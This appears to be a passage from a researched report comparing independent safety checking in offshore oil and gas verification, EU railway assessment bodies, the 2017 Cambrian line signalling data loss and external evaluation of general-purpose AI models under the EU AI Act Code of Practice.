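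The same people were more critical of their methods, which makes those answers easier to believe. Of the 30, 22 disagreed that verification bodies use a comprehensive method to review performance standards, and said they relied heavily on experience. They also reported that duty holders seldom involve them in risk assessments or accident investigations. That fits the pilot's conclusion, since the line of sight begins with risk assessment. Nawaz and colleagues recommend training verifiers to challenge both performance standards and risk assessments.

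They also examined reports from ten verifiers on 20 crewed installations run by eight duty holders. Over the five years, the verifiers made 132 recommendations about deluge systems. Of these, 28 concerned fire pumps, and the other 104 involved nine recurring kinds of fault, such as blocked nozzles and corroded pipework. About a third concerned postponed maintenance or poor test records. Only one recommendation was at Level 3.

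This is the best available evidence on the question that Key Programme 3 left open. On these installations, the verifiers noticed that deluge systems were failing and told the duty holders, who seem to have dealt with each fault separately without removing the causes. Nawaz and colleagues suggest that the verifiers share the blame, because they reported offshore surveys and onshore audits separately, so repeated Level 2 findings about one system did not add up to a Level 3. The sample is small and comes from one firm's database, and the researchers warn against applying the findings to every British installation.

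HSE still inspects verification as a separate subject. It judges operators against a set of inspection guides, including one on the management and verification of critical elements (version dated March 2020). Operators that perform poorly can expect more frequent and deeper inspections.

Enforcement figures give only limited information about verification. HSE's *Annual offshore statistics and regulatory activity report 2024* (2026) covers that year's enforcement, and the training firm Astutis counts 616 non-compliance issues, which led to 21 improvement notices, two prohibition notices and no prosecutions. These totals cover more than verification. Even a count of notices about verification schemes would probably miss some verification failures, because a fault that a verifier should have caught may lead to a notice about the equipment instead. For example, neither of Repsol's notices over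 Fulmar A was about its verification scheme.

### Whether verification has reduced accidents

No study compares accident rates with and without verification. Researchers funded by HSE came closest in HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*. They tried to estimate what would have happened if the old certification regime had continued, and to compare the costs and benefits. They could not find enough cost data or separate the effects of verification from those of other changes, so they compared the two regimes using the opinions of people they interviewed in the industry.

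Leaks are easier to count than disasters because they happen more often. By Lauder's figures, reported releases of oil and gas fell from 187 in 2009/10 to 126 two years later, while Level 3 findings were also falling. But the industry had just set a target of halving releases and was putting extra effort into meeting it, so verification cannot explain the whole fall in releases and may explain none of it.

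Nawaz and colleagues claim that British waters have had no major accident since the safety case regulations of 1992. They must mean a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, because they cite five recent gas or oil releases that could each have caused a major accident. Verification may not explain this record, because the regulations brought in safety cases several years before verification, and a new regulator had also taken over. Disasters of that size were rare under the old rules too, with more than 22 years between the loss of the Sea Gem and the explosion on Piper Alpha.

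## Assessment bodies for changes to European railways

Under European railway law, an independent assessment body (AsBo) checks changes to systems that already carry passengers, such as a train operator's proposal to fit a new type of door. The AsBo's work normally starts when someone proposes a change and ends when it delivers a report on that change, whereas an offshore verifier's work continues for as long as the installation operates.

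The rules began with a 2009 EU regulation. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Lessons learned from 10 years of using the CSM* (2021), they became law for technical changes in July 2010. From 2012 they also covered changes to operations and organisation. The current version is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) (Regulation 402/2013), which has applied since 21 May 2015. A 2015 amendment added numerical design targets.

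Besides safety, the regulation is meant to help open the railway market. Member states had different ways of showing that railway equipment was safe, and the Commission regarded this as an obstacle. If every country trusts one independent report, nobody has to repeat the work in each country. The regulation therefore limits what authorities may ask for once an assessment body has reported.

### Deciding whether a change is significant

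In a hypothetical example, an operator wants to replace the compressed-air doors on 50 trains with electric ones. Software in each new door will unlock it once the driver has released the doors and the train's computer signals that the train is standing still.

The operator is the proposer, the party that wants the change and must manage its risks. (A proposer can also be a track owner, a maintenance company or a manufacturer.) Unless a national rule settles the matter, the proposer first considers whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer decides by expert judgement whether the change is significant, using six criteria:

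- the credible worst case if the new system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it
- how new the change is, to the industry or to the proposer
- how complex it is
- whether anyone can monitor it throughout its life and intervene
- whether the proposer can go back to the old system
- what the change adds up to when combined with recent ones that the proposer judged not significant

The new doors would probably count as a significant change because a passenger could fall from a moving train and the operator has never used this software.

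Regulation 402/2013 requires an AsBo only for a significant change, and the proposer, the company whose work the AsBo would check, decides whether a change is significant. Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, guidance from the European Union Agency for Railways (the Agency), places that decision outside the AsBo's work. A proposer that decides that a change is not significant must document its reasons, which the national safety authority can examine when it supervises the company. It must also still control the risks of the change, as SaRS's *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers to webinar questions, points out.

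Companies seldom decide that a change requires an assessment body. *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018) found that they treated fewer than 5% of changes as significant. Most changes to a railway are presumably small, so the figure does not prove that companies evade the rules. However, the report also found a shortage of people competent in railway risk assessment, and concluded that this "can only encourage companies" to go on classifying changes as non-significant. The evidence is limited, because only 38 of the 115 bodies that the Agency consulted replied to its survey. About half of the national safety authorities did not reply, although the law obliges them to help.

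### From hazard to safety requirement

For a significant change, the proposer first defines the system: its purpose, functions, boundary and environment, the safety measures already in place, and the assumptions that limit the assessment. The definition must include interfaces with other equipment. For the doors, that means the speed signal from the train's computer, even though another company built the computer.

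A competent team then identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard record, which lists the measures against each hazard and who must manage it. A door could open while the train is moving, trap a passenger's coat as the train leaves, or stay shut in a fire. The speed signal creates a less obvious hazard. When a train brakes on wet rails, its wheels can lock and slide, and a sensor that counts wheel turns then reads zero while the train is still moving. The door software could then treat the train as stationary. The team need not analyse a hazard further if its risk is so small that no extra measure would be reasonable, but it must still record the hazard and justify classifying the risk this way so that the AsBo can check it.

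For every other hazard, the proposer must show in one of three ways that the risk is acceptable. The proposer chooses which way to use, and the AsBo may not impose one.

A code of practice is a written set of rules that controls a hazard if people apply it correctly. To prevent injuries from closing doors, for example, the operator could follow a published standard that limits how hard a door may press on an obstacle. The code must be relevant to the hazard. It must also be widely recognised in the railway industry, or else the proposer must justify it and the AsBo must find it acceptable. Once a suitable code controls a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable under the regulation without further analysis.

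**Comparison with a reference system.** A reference system is one that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. Its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must be similar to those of the new system. The old doors might serve as a reference for how quickly passengers can get out, but would be a poor one for the wheel-slide hazard, because no software decided when to unlock them. Where the new system differs from the reference, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe.

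In **explicit risk estimation**, the proposer estimates how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, in numbers, words or both. The 2015 amendment set targets for electrical, electronic and programmable systems. If the failure of a function could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷. A single door opening while the train is moving probably belongs in the less severe class, but a software fault that released every door on a crowded train could belong in the more severe one.

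The number of failures these targets allow depends heavily on how the proposer defines the function. Suppose each of the 50 trains has 20 doors and runs for 5,000 hours a year. If the proposer applies 10⁻⁷ to each door separately, the fleet runs for 5 million door-hours a year, and the target allows a dangerous failure every two years on average. If it applies the same figure to all the doors of a train together, the fleet runs for 250,000 train-hours a year, and the target allows one every 40 years.

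A low failure rate would not deal with wheel slide, because nothing breaks when the wheels slide. The software does what its designers specified, and would do so every time. The regulation calls this a systematic failure. The proposer must control such failures through safety and quality processes strict enough for the target, and must record the conditions under which the doors are safe to fit to the train. The numerical targets do not apply to purely mechanical parts such as a latch.

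The measures the proposer selects become safety requirements. One might be that a door stays locked unless two independent signals show that the train is stationary. Before accepting the change, the proposer must demonstrate that the doors meet every requirement. Any new hazard found during the demonstration goes back through the assessment. If the second signal has to come from the supplier of the train's computer, the hazard counts as controlled only when that supplier has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.

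### What the assessment body judges

The proposer must appoint the AsBo at the earliest appropriate stage. Jovicic would prefer the AsBo to start before the first risk results exist, so that the proposer has time to correct mistakes. The AsBo has to judge both whether the proposer applied the risk process suitably and whether the results are suitable. An assessor who made only the first judgement would only be inspecting the process, and might not notice that the qualified participants in a hazard workshop had never mentioned wheel slide.

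The European Union Agency for Railways' *Working method of the Assessment Body* reports that some assessors thought it enough to check that the proposer had gone through the steps, and expected somebody else to do any deeper technical assessment. The Agency rejected this narrow reading of their task, and the cooperation group of assessment bodies accepted the Agency's fuller method as a "recommendation for use" in June 2019. These recommendations are guidance, and the Agency's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* lists a memorandum on applying them voluntarily.

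Under the recommended method, the AsBo first reads enough to understand the change and how the proposer has organised the work. It then plans its assessment around the risks it considers highest, however the proposer ranked them. These include anything that could cause a collision, a derailment or another well-known type of accident, such as a fall from a train. The AsBo need not tell the proposer its strategy in detail, because the proposer might then concentrate on the parts it expects the AsBo to examine.

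The AsBo does not check everything. It takes samples, and for the highest risks it carries out a "vertical slice" assessment, which follows the risk through every step of the process. For wheel slide, the assessor might work through these points:

1. whether the hazard team included someone who understood the brakes
2. whether the hazard record describes the false standstill signal and names a company to deal with it
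3. whether the two signals in the safety requirement are really independent, or both come from the same wheel sensor
4. whether the software that the supplier delivered contains the requirement
5. whether anyone tested a door with the wheels sliding
6. whether the maintenance manual tells technicians to check both signals

This resembles the "line of sight" that HSE's specialists followed in their offshore pilot. A fault in one slice can also cast doubt on how hazards outside the sample were assessed. For example, if the team had no brake specialist, its work on other interfaces is worth rechecking. The AsBo can read documents, interview staff, observe work and check whether the people who assessed the risks were competent to do so.

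A hazard missing from the record is as hard to catch as an element missing from an offshore verifier's list, so the Agency asks AsBos to pay particular attention to how the proposer looked for hazards. Independent checkers can still miss a hazard, as they did before the 2017 failure on the Cambrian line.

When the AsBo finds a problem, it should tell the proposer promptly, by telephone if necessary, and confirm it in writing. It logs every issue with a priority and tracks it until the proposer resolves it or the AsBo records it as open in the final report. The AsBo may explain how to interpret a standard, but it may not tell the operator to adopt a particular solution, such as fitting a radar speed sensor, because it would then have to assess its own solution.

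### The assessment report and the proposer's declaration

Annex III of the regulation requires the report to identify the AsBo and to give the assessment's plan, scope, limits and results, any cases of non-compliance, the AsBo's recommendations, and the conclusions. Under the European Union Agency for Railways' *Harmonised template for the AsBo safety assessment report*, which the AsBos' cooperation group accepted in March 2023, the AsBo should also show how thorough its work was by stating at what stage the proposer brought it in, listing and justifying its samples, and naming its assessors and their roles. If it only read documents and interviewed nobody, it should explain why.

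Under the template, the AsBo also divides open issues into "blocking" ones, which prevent a positive report, and "non-blocking" ones. It must justify calling an issue non-blocking. If nobody had tested the doors while the wheels were sliding, that would surely be blocking, but a spelling mistake in the manual would not. The report lists any conditions for safe use, such as a regular test of the second speed signal, and ends with a clear statement on the process and the suitability of its results.

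The proposer decides "if and how" to take the report's conclusions into account and must justify and document any disagreement. The proposer then signs a declaration that "all identified hazards and associated risks are controlled to an acceptable level". Because the declaration covers only identified hazards, an operator that never thought of wheel slide could sign it in good faith.

Some significant changes need no authorisation, so the proposer itself accepts them as safe, and the safety authority may look at the work only later, during supervision. Where a vehicle or other major subsystem does need authorisation, the national safety authority must accept the declaration. It may not request more checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

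A new AsBo assessing the same system also may not call an earlier report into question. But the earlier acceptance applies to the new assessment only if the system will work under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and the earlier assessment used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. Approval of the doors for a dry metro tunnel would not cover a line where wet leaves make the wheels slide in autumn.

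The report therefore constrains authorities more than the proposer. An operator can overrule an unfavourable conclusion by documenting its reasons, while an authority that distrusts a favourable one must show a danger. The rules are stricter in places. According to Jovicic (2022), in *Clarification Note on the acceptance by a NoBo of the results*, one clause of the technical specification for freight wagons requires a positive assessment from an AsBo. An authority that finds fault with an AsBo's work can also complain to the body that accredited or recognised the AsBo.

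### Types of independence

Annex II requires every AsBo to meet ISO/IEC 17020:2012, the international standard for bodies that carry out inspections. The standard distinguishes three types of independence:

- Type A is a third party. It does not design, make, supply, use or maintain the kind of thing it inspects, and it has no link to a company that does.
- Type B is a separate and identifiable part of a company that does some of those things, and it inspects only for that company.
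- Type C also belongs to such a company but may work for outside customers. It need not be a separate department, provided that the company keeps responsibility for inspection apart from responsibility for the other work.

The regulation allows all three. Jovicic explains that an AsBo of any type must be independent of the design, risk assessment, manufacture, supply, installation, operation and maintenance of the system under assessment. It must also be free of pressures and incentives, especially financial ones, that could affect its judgement. The operator's own safety department could therefore assess the new doors if its assessors had no part in choosing them or analysing their hazards and will not operate or maintain them. The department would also need accreditation or recognition as an AsBo. The rules on in-house checkers are clearer here than offshore, where British law neither expressly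 permits nor excludes them.

The Agency allows type C because experts are scarce. In some technical fields a proposer may find nobody suitable outside the companies involved, and Jovicic accepts that competence "may be preferred to full independence" in such cases. This is somewhat at odds with the 2022 clarification note, in which Jovicic insists that neither the regulation nor the standard ranks the three types by impartiality or quality. The note was needed because some other assessors had been refusing reports from types B and C. Its reading of the law is convincing, but it does not show that employees are as willing as outsiders to fail a project that their own company wants.

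A type A body has a commercial tie to the proposer, which normally chooses and hires the AsBo. The standard's rule on financial pressure addresses this directly, unlike the British offshore test of independence.

### Competence, accreditation and surveillance

In addition to the general standard, Annex II requires an AsBo to understand risk management, the parts of the railway that the change affects, and how to apply or audit safety and quality management systems. Its accreditation or recognition specifies the areas in which it may work: infrastructure, energy, signalling and train control, rolling stock, traffic operation, maintenance, or the safe integration of a system into the railway as a whole. An AsBo assessing the new doors would need to be covered for rolling stock, and preferably for integration too, because the wheel-slide hazard involves the interaction between the doors and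 the rest of the train.

The European Union Agency for Railways' *AsBo technical knowledge and competence requirements for the different areas* states that competence belongs to the organisation, so not every assessor must meet every requirement, but the organisation must be able to assemble a competent team for each project. The Agency considers it more important for at least one team member to understand the whole system and its interfaces than to be the best expert in a single field. The team must be able to call on specialists when it needs them. If the organisation subcontracts part of the assessment, it remains responsible for that part and must itself hold accreditation or recognition for the competence involved.

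An outside body checks that an assessment body (AsBo) meets the required criteria. This is a major difference from offshore verification, where the duty holder has to satisfy itself that its verifier is competent. Either the national accreditation body accredits the AsBo, or another national body recognises it using the same criteria. Accreditation bodies from other countries review the national accreditation body's own work. Under either route, the European Union Agency for Railways expects at least three checks: evidence of staff competence, interviews with a sample of staff, and a review of some of the AsBo's reports or work.

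Recognition exists mainly for in-house bodies. A safety authority already examines a train operator's management system before issuing its safety certificate, and can also consider then whether the operator is able to act as an AsBo. The same authority may later have to accept declarations that rest on the in-house body's reports. Recognition granted this way lasts as long as the certificate, and in most other cases it lasts at most five years. The recognising body must carry out periodic surveillance of the AsBo, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw recognition if the AsBo no longer meets the criteria. Accreditation bodies have similar duties. At the end of 2017, the Agency's public register contained 65 AsBos.

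Article 12 of the regulation lets a proposer use a body with neither accreditation nor recognition if other countries will not have to recognise the change. The body must still be competent, independent and impartial, but the safety authority can agree to relax the other requirements. Jovicic advises using this exception rarely, partly because Article 12 does not name anyone to check that such a body meets even the relaxed criteria.

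### Notified bodies, safety assessors and safety authorities

Several other organisations may examine the same doors, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Organisation | What it does about the doors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AsBo | Judges how the operator managed the risks and whether the results are suitable | Type A, B or C, with accreditation or recognition |
| Notified body | Checks the doors against the EU's technical specifications for interoperability | Third party that a member state has notified |
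| Designated body | Checks national rules on points that the EU specifications leave open | Designated by a member state |
| Independent safety assessor | Assesses the software under the European EN 5012x standards or their rolling stock counterpart, EN 50657 | No compulsory accreditation |
| Safety authority | Decides whether the modified trains may enter service | Public authority |

A notified body compares a product with written requirements, whereas an AsBo has to consider hazards that no specification mentions. Jovicic expects most hazards to be of this kind, especially those at interfaces. The two tasks overlap where a specification calls for a risk assessment, as the one for passenger trains does for exterior doors. That specification allows two methods. Under one, the applicant may appoint either a notified body or an AsBo to assess the demonstration; under the other, it must appoint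 an AsBo. If an AsBo does the assessment, the notified body must accept it unless it can justify and document its doubts about the assumptions or results. Notified bodies had been refusing reports from type B and C AsBos because they mistakenly believed that AsBos were their subcontractors.

The independent safety assessor does work similar to an AsBo's but has a weaker legal position. The EN 5012x standards specify how competent and independent the assessor must be, but they do not require anyone to prove this to an outside authority. EN 50128 and EN 50129 require an assessor only for signalling, whereas an AsBo may have to assess a new timetable or a reorganised maintenance department. One firm can fill both roles if it meets both sets of requirements. If a separate assessor has already reported, the AsBo need not rely on that report unless it can verify the assessor's competence, independence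 and methods, or ask for further checks.

A national safety authority may act as an AsBo in certain cases that need its authorisation or a new safety certificate. It must then be able to show that its work as an AsBo is independent of its other functions.

### Vehicle authorisation and Britain's version

Regulation 2018/545, a later law on authorising railway vehicles, largely stops proposers from avoiding an AsBo when they change trains. Article 13 requires the applicant to identify and manage all the requirements that a vehicle must meet, a process known as requirements capture. The Czech rail authority, Drážní úřad, explains in *CSM (Common Safety Method)* that an AsBo's report must now always form part of the authorisation process, whether or not the change is significant. So if the new doors need authorisation, the operator cannot avoid an assessment by calling them a minor change. The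 significance test still applies in full to changes in track, trackside signalling and organisation.

Requirements capture also covers matters beyond safety, such as health and technical compatibility, which the risk process was not designed for. A hazard record is suited to the risk of a door opening while the train is moving, but not to recording whether the door is compatible with the train's electrical supply. Drážní úřad acknowledges this mismatch and accepts the use of the safety method for every requirement until it is clear how to adapt it. Its *Information for assessment bodies (AsBo)* adds that assessment bodies now have wider powers and much wider responsibilities, and that those who accredit or recognise them must test a broader range of competence.

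Britain kept Regulation 402/2013 when it left the EU and amended it by a 2019 statutory instrument. The amendments removed the opening article, which concerns the European market, and the provision under which a member state recognises its own safety authority as an AsBo. They also replaced the definitions. The articles on independent assessment and on accreditation or recognition remain, with changes to their wording.

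Britain also belongs to the international rail convention COTIF, whose risk assessment rules Jovicic describes as equivalent to the EU's. Under those rules, EU countries and non-EU members of the convention must recognise reports from each other's AsBos, provided the AsBos are accredited or recognised to the same criteria. A British AsBo's report on the new doors should therefore in principle still count in France.

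## The 2017 loss of speed restriction data on the Cambrian line

Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway network, relied partly on safety work the supplier had done for a railway in France when it approved new signalling for the Cambrian lines in Wales. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Welsh coast without the speed limits that protected people at level crossings. Nobody was hurt. An independent safety assessor, a notified body and a panel of Network Rail's experts had each examined part of the system or its paperwork before it opened, but none had found the fault. Most of the evidence comes from the final report of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

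### How a speed restriction reached the driver

A temporary speed restriction lowers the maximum speed at one place for a limited time. On most British lines, trackside signs mark it and magnets between the rails set off a warning in the cab. The Cambrian lines have no such signs. They are Britain's pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which came fully into use there in March 2011. ERTMS sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed by radio, shows them to the driver on a screen, and supervises the train's speed automatically.

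Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force in October 2017, all on the coast line between Dovey Junction and Pwllheli. Without them, people using level crossings would not have seen a train early enough to cross safely. Such restrictions normally last no more than six months, but these dated from 2014 to 2016. They had stayed in place because Network Rail was planning to close or upgrade the crossings instead of lowering the speed permanently.

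Signallers at Machynlleth typed each speed restriction into a computer system called GEST. GEST passed it to the radio block centre, the computer that sends trains their instructions. The radio block centre reported back which restrictions it held, and GEST showed them as flags on the signallers' screen, green if a restriction was in force and red if there was an error.

The radio block centre stored permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but a restart erased temporary ones. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to conflicts it could not resolve, and each time GEST had to send the temporary restrictions again. Before trains could move, a signaller compared the screen with a printed list and, if the two matched, clicked a button to unlock the radio block centre.

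### The restart and the green flags

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested a stretch of track that the system had already allocated to another train, and the radio block centre restarted. GEST sent the centre no speed restrictions. But the flags on the screen were green, the unlock button worked, and staff resumed normal service at about 23:19.

The first train next morning left at 07:17. Three drivers drove the line without reporting that the restrictions were missing from their screens, although their weekly notices listed them. At around 10:02, the fourth train ran through a 30 km/h (19 mph) restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h (50 mph), and its driver then reported the fault. At many of the other sites, station stops or permanent limits kept trains slow, according to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line*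 (2018).

The GEST server's software had three linked parts. One communicated with the signallers' terminal and another with the radio block centre. The third, the Operation thread, carried data between them, and it had stopped. The restrictions therefore never reached the radio block centre, and the terminal received no message that they were missing. The terminal was designed to receive updates only when something changed, so it kept showing the old flags. Alarms monitored the two communication links, which were still working, but nothing monitored the Operation thread.

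The fault produced two faint signs. When the thread stopped, an error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The green flags also return all at once with this fault, rather than one by one as they do after a normal restart. The signallers' procedure did not require them to watch the flags return.

### The gap in the safety argument

The European specification required the system to manage speed limits, including temporary ones, to safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels. Level 4 corresponds to a tolerable rate of about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST met only level 2, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), relied on the signaller's check to catch any wrong data from GEST before a train moved.

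This argument works only if a single fault cannot affect both the upload and the information on the screen. Nobody wrote that down as a requirement. Ansaldo's engineers in France drew up the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain wrote the software. The Spanish team put both functions through the Operation thread, and RAIB thinks the team probably did not know that the functions needed separate routes.

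Ansaldo had later chances to notice the problem. Its hazard analysts considered that GEST might display the wrong restrictions, and they wrote a requirement that the displayed data "shall always be consistent" with the data from the radio block centre. But they did not identify that one stopped thread could break this consistency. Test 27, which was meant to validate the requirement, could not have shown whether the system met it. Because nobody can test every state of complex software, engineers normally also analyse on paper how it might fail. Ansaldo could not produce a record of such an analysis for this requirement.

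The European standard EN 50129 describes three levels of safety case: one for a reusable product, one for a type of application and one for a particular site. GEST had no product safety case. Ansaldo instead compared the Cambrian version with the one it was developing for a high-speed line in eastern France, and argued that the differences did not reduce safety. In a report that Network Rail countersigned, Ansaldo stated that the French product "meets safety requirements", without mentioning that its design was unfinished.

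Stewart (2020), of the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, reproduces Hitachi's dates in a letter also titled *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*. The French signalling first entered service in December 2013, more than two and a half years after the Welsh system that relied on it. By then Ansaldo had moved the French line's temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart. It did so because maintenance staff at a separate site controlled the restrictions, and signallers would have had to ask them to check a screen after every restart. The change also happened to remove the hazard. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but thought the signallers' check was enough.

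### What each checker examined

Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, came closest to the problem. It raised a finding in its most serious category because it had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST. Ansaldo replied that there was no product safety case because its French customer, the national railway SNCF, had not required one. (Hitachi later told RAIB that writing one would have been impossible, since GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software.)

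In place of the missing report, Ansaldo supplied SNCF's comments on a safety analysis of the whole French signalling system. SNCF had raised five issues relevant to GEST, and the French project had closed all of them. Lloyd's Register Rail concluded that GEST had undergone an independent assessment that left no significant issues open, so it closed its own finding. But SNCF had reviewed a design that was still changing, for a line where signallers would not operate GEST.

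Network Rail's System Review Panel then decided whether the safety case was acceptable, taking into account the issues the assessor had identified. Because the finding had been closed, the panel had little reason to notice that a product safety case was missing. RAIB considers it "possible" that the panel would have asked for more evidence if the finding had stayed open. It believes that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the weakness.

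The notified body assessed the signalling against the EU's technical specification. The specification did not cover GEST, so the notified body did not have to examine in detail how GEST worked.

As the customer, Network Rail had a large part in developing the requirements under the European standards. It reviewed and accepted the GEST specifications without noticing that they did not mention separate routes for the data. Although Network Rail had hired contractors with experience of ERTMS and set up groups of outside experts, RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to review the GEST requirements rigorously. Network Rail had not asked anyone else to do so either, because the remits it gave the assessor and the review groups did not include a critical assessment of those specifications.

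### The rules when the line was equipped

Lloyd's Register Rail was not acting as an AsBo. Network Rail's own standard required an independent safety assessor to review safety cases before they went to the panel. The engineering rules were the 1999 to 2003 versions of the EN 5012x standards. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), the first EU regulation on assessment bodies, applied to some significant signalling changes from 19 July 2010, eight months before the Cambrian system was fully in use. However, it exempted projects already at an advanced stage when it came into force in 2009. The Cambrian project was probably exempt, since Ansaldo developed GEST in about 2009, but RAIB does not discuss this.

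The regulation might have helped, because the French version of GEST would not have met its criteria for a reference system. That version had not yet entered service, and different staff would use it. Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas (2022), in *Redefining rail systems verification and validation*, argue that a competent review against these criteria would have identified the difference in use. They were writing with hindsight and promoting their own method, in which the customer reviews an outline safety case before signing a contract. A review that early might have revealed who would operate the French terminals, but it could not have covered a later change to the French design.

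### What the investigators could not establish

While restoring the service on 20 October, staff deleted the GEST database, and the system overwrote its event log. Neither Network Rail nor Ansaldo had given them guidance on what to save. Few of the original design records survived, so Ansaldo had to build a replica in France and work out from the software how GEST operated.

Engineers reproduced the failure on the replica by stopping the Operation thread, and no other fault they tried matched what had happened. They also found that a corrupted database entry could stop the thread. This fits what the technicians saw on the day. A second server loaded with data from the first showed the same error message as the replica later did, and clearing the first server's database cured the fault. RAIB therefore regards corruption as the probable trigger, but it cannot rule out others, such as electromagnetic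 interference or a power fault. If the database was corrupted, RAIB could not tell whether the cause was a person, a software error or failing hardware.

The system clearly had a single point of failure, whatever triggered the failure, but it is less clear why so many people missed it. RAIB could not establish why the hazard analysis overlooked the Operation thread. It also chose not to reconstruct exactly how Ansaldo missed the weakness, reasoning that every organisation involved had since changed its processes.

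### Recommendations and response

RAIB made five recommendations:

1. Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for its role as a customer for safety-critical software, covering the role of independent assessors and reliance on systems accepted elsewhere.
2. Hitachi should review its safety processes.
3. Network Rail should improve how it collects and shares lessons from software failures.
4. Network Rail and Hitachi should make sure that staff save useful data after a failure.
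5. Hitachi should provide a technical solution, to level 4, that ensures the correct restrictions are in place after a restart.

None of RAIB's recommendations was addressed to the assessor. The assessor's successor, Ricardo, told RAIB that it had already revised its methods while seeking accreditation. It said it now looks more systematically for written assumptions and for evidence that each safety requirement has been met.

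At first, staff at Machynlleth re-entered the restrictions by hand and ran a test train after every restart. A software update in March 2019 removed the cause of the October restart, and a year later Network Rail said there had been no restarts since (Stewart, 2021). Stewart's letter, the second with the same title, also confirms that Hitachi had written instructions for saving data.

The permanent fix, memory that keeps temporary speed restrictions through a restart, came into use in May 2022. In the letter that closed the third and fifth recommendations, Stewart (2024) reports that tests showed the original failure could no longer occur. But testing cannot guarantee that software will work correctly, so the claim that the new system reaches level 4 rests mainly on compliance with the development standards. An assessor, NCB, checked that compliance, and a review panel made the final check.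 The fix therefore depends on the same kind of checking as the original system, though it no longer needs a signaller to notice a missing restriction.

In response to the first recommendation, the industry body RSSB published a new standard in September 2022. Network Rail's licence requires it to follow that standard or an equivalent. In the letter closing the recommendation, Stewart (2023) describes the standard as a collection of practices that projects should already have been using. RSSB's *New standard helps software reliability, improves safety, and saves £8.2m* credits the standard with a significant fall in incidents caused partly by software, but gives no incident figures.

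ORR asked Hitachi further questions before accepting its response to the second recommendation in December 2020, and some of the answers lacked detail. When asked how it recorded its safety analysis of degraded operation and used that analysis to prevent errors, Hitachi replied "See previous response", referring to a general description of its procedures. Hitachi was more specific about reusing approved systems, for which it now follows a published guide.

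### Narrow remits and substitute documents

Each limit on the checking had a reason, but together the limits left no independent checker responsible for reading the GEST requirements critically. RAIB reminds independent assessors, including AsBos, to find out how broad and thorough someone else's review was before accepting its conclusions, and to confirm that a product's earlier use was comparable. This matters even more under the current EU rules, which discourage a second AsBo from reopening the first one's work.

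Lloyd's Register Rail noticed that the evidence was incomplete but mistakenly accepted a document that addressed a different question. More reading might not have been enough, because the file would not show a requirement that nobody had written, just as an offshore verifier's reports do not reveal equipment missing from its list. Simon French, then Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said in a RAIB statement, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast lines* (2019), that digital systems often consist of "black boxes" bought off the shelf or imported from another application, and that it is hard to know how each one works or might fail. In 2018 Ansaldo's engineers reproduced the failure by stopping one thread on a replica. An assessor would have needed to know how GEST worked internally to ask for that test before the line opened.

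## External evaluation in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Offshore and on railways, binding law makes a company responsible for safety and also requires an independent check. For the most capable AI models, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes developers responsible for the risks, but the specific duty to bring in external evaluators appears in the Code of Practice, which developers may decline to sign.

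### A legal duty and a voluntary code

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model carries it if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission supervises them through its AI Office and has had enforcement powers since August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*.

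The Code's Safety and Security chapter describes one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the text (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) at the Commission's request. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, but the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 comparative survey, only harmonised standards, published in the EU's Official Journal, create a legal presumption of compliance.

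A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still meet Article 55 in some other way. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code informs the Commission's assessment of these alternatives. A non-signatory that uses no external evaluators may therefore have to explain why, even though the Code does not bind it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU.

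### The Framework and the Model Report

A signatory sets out its safety argument in two documents. The Framework, which covers all of the company's models, describes how the company assesses systemic risks. It also defines tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Model Report, the Code's nearest equivalent to a safety case, covers a particular model. In it, the company gives the AI Office "a detailed justification" for judging the risks acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

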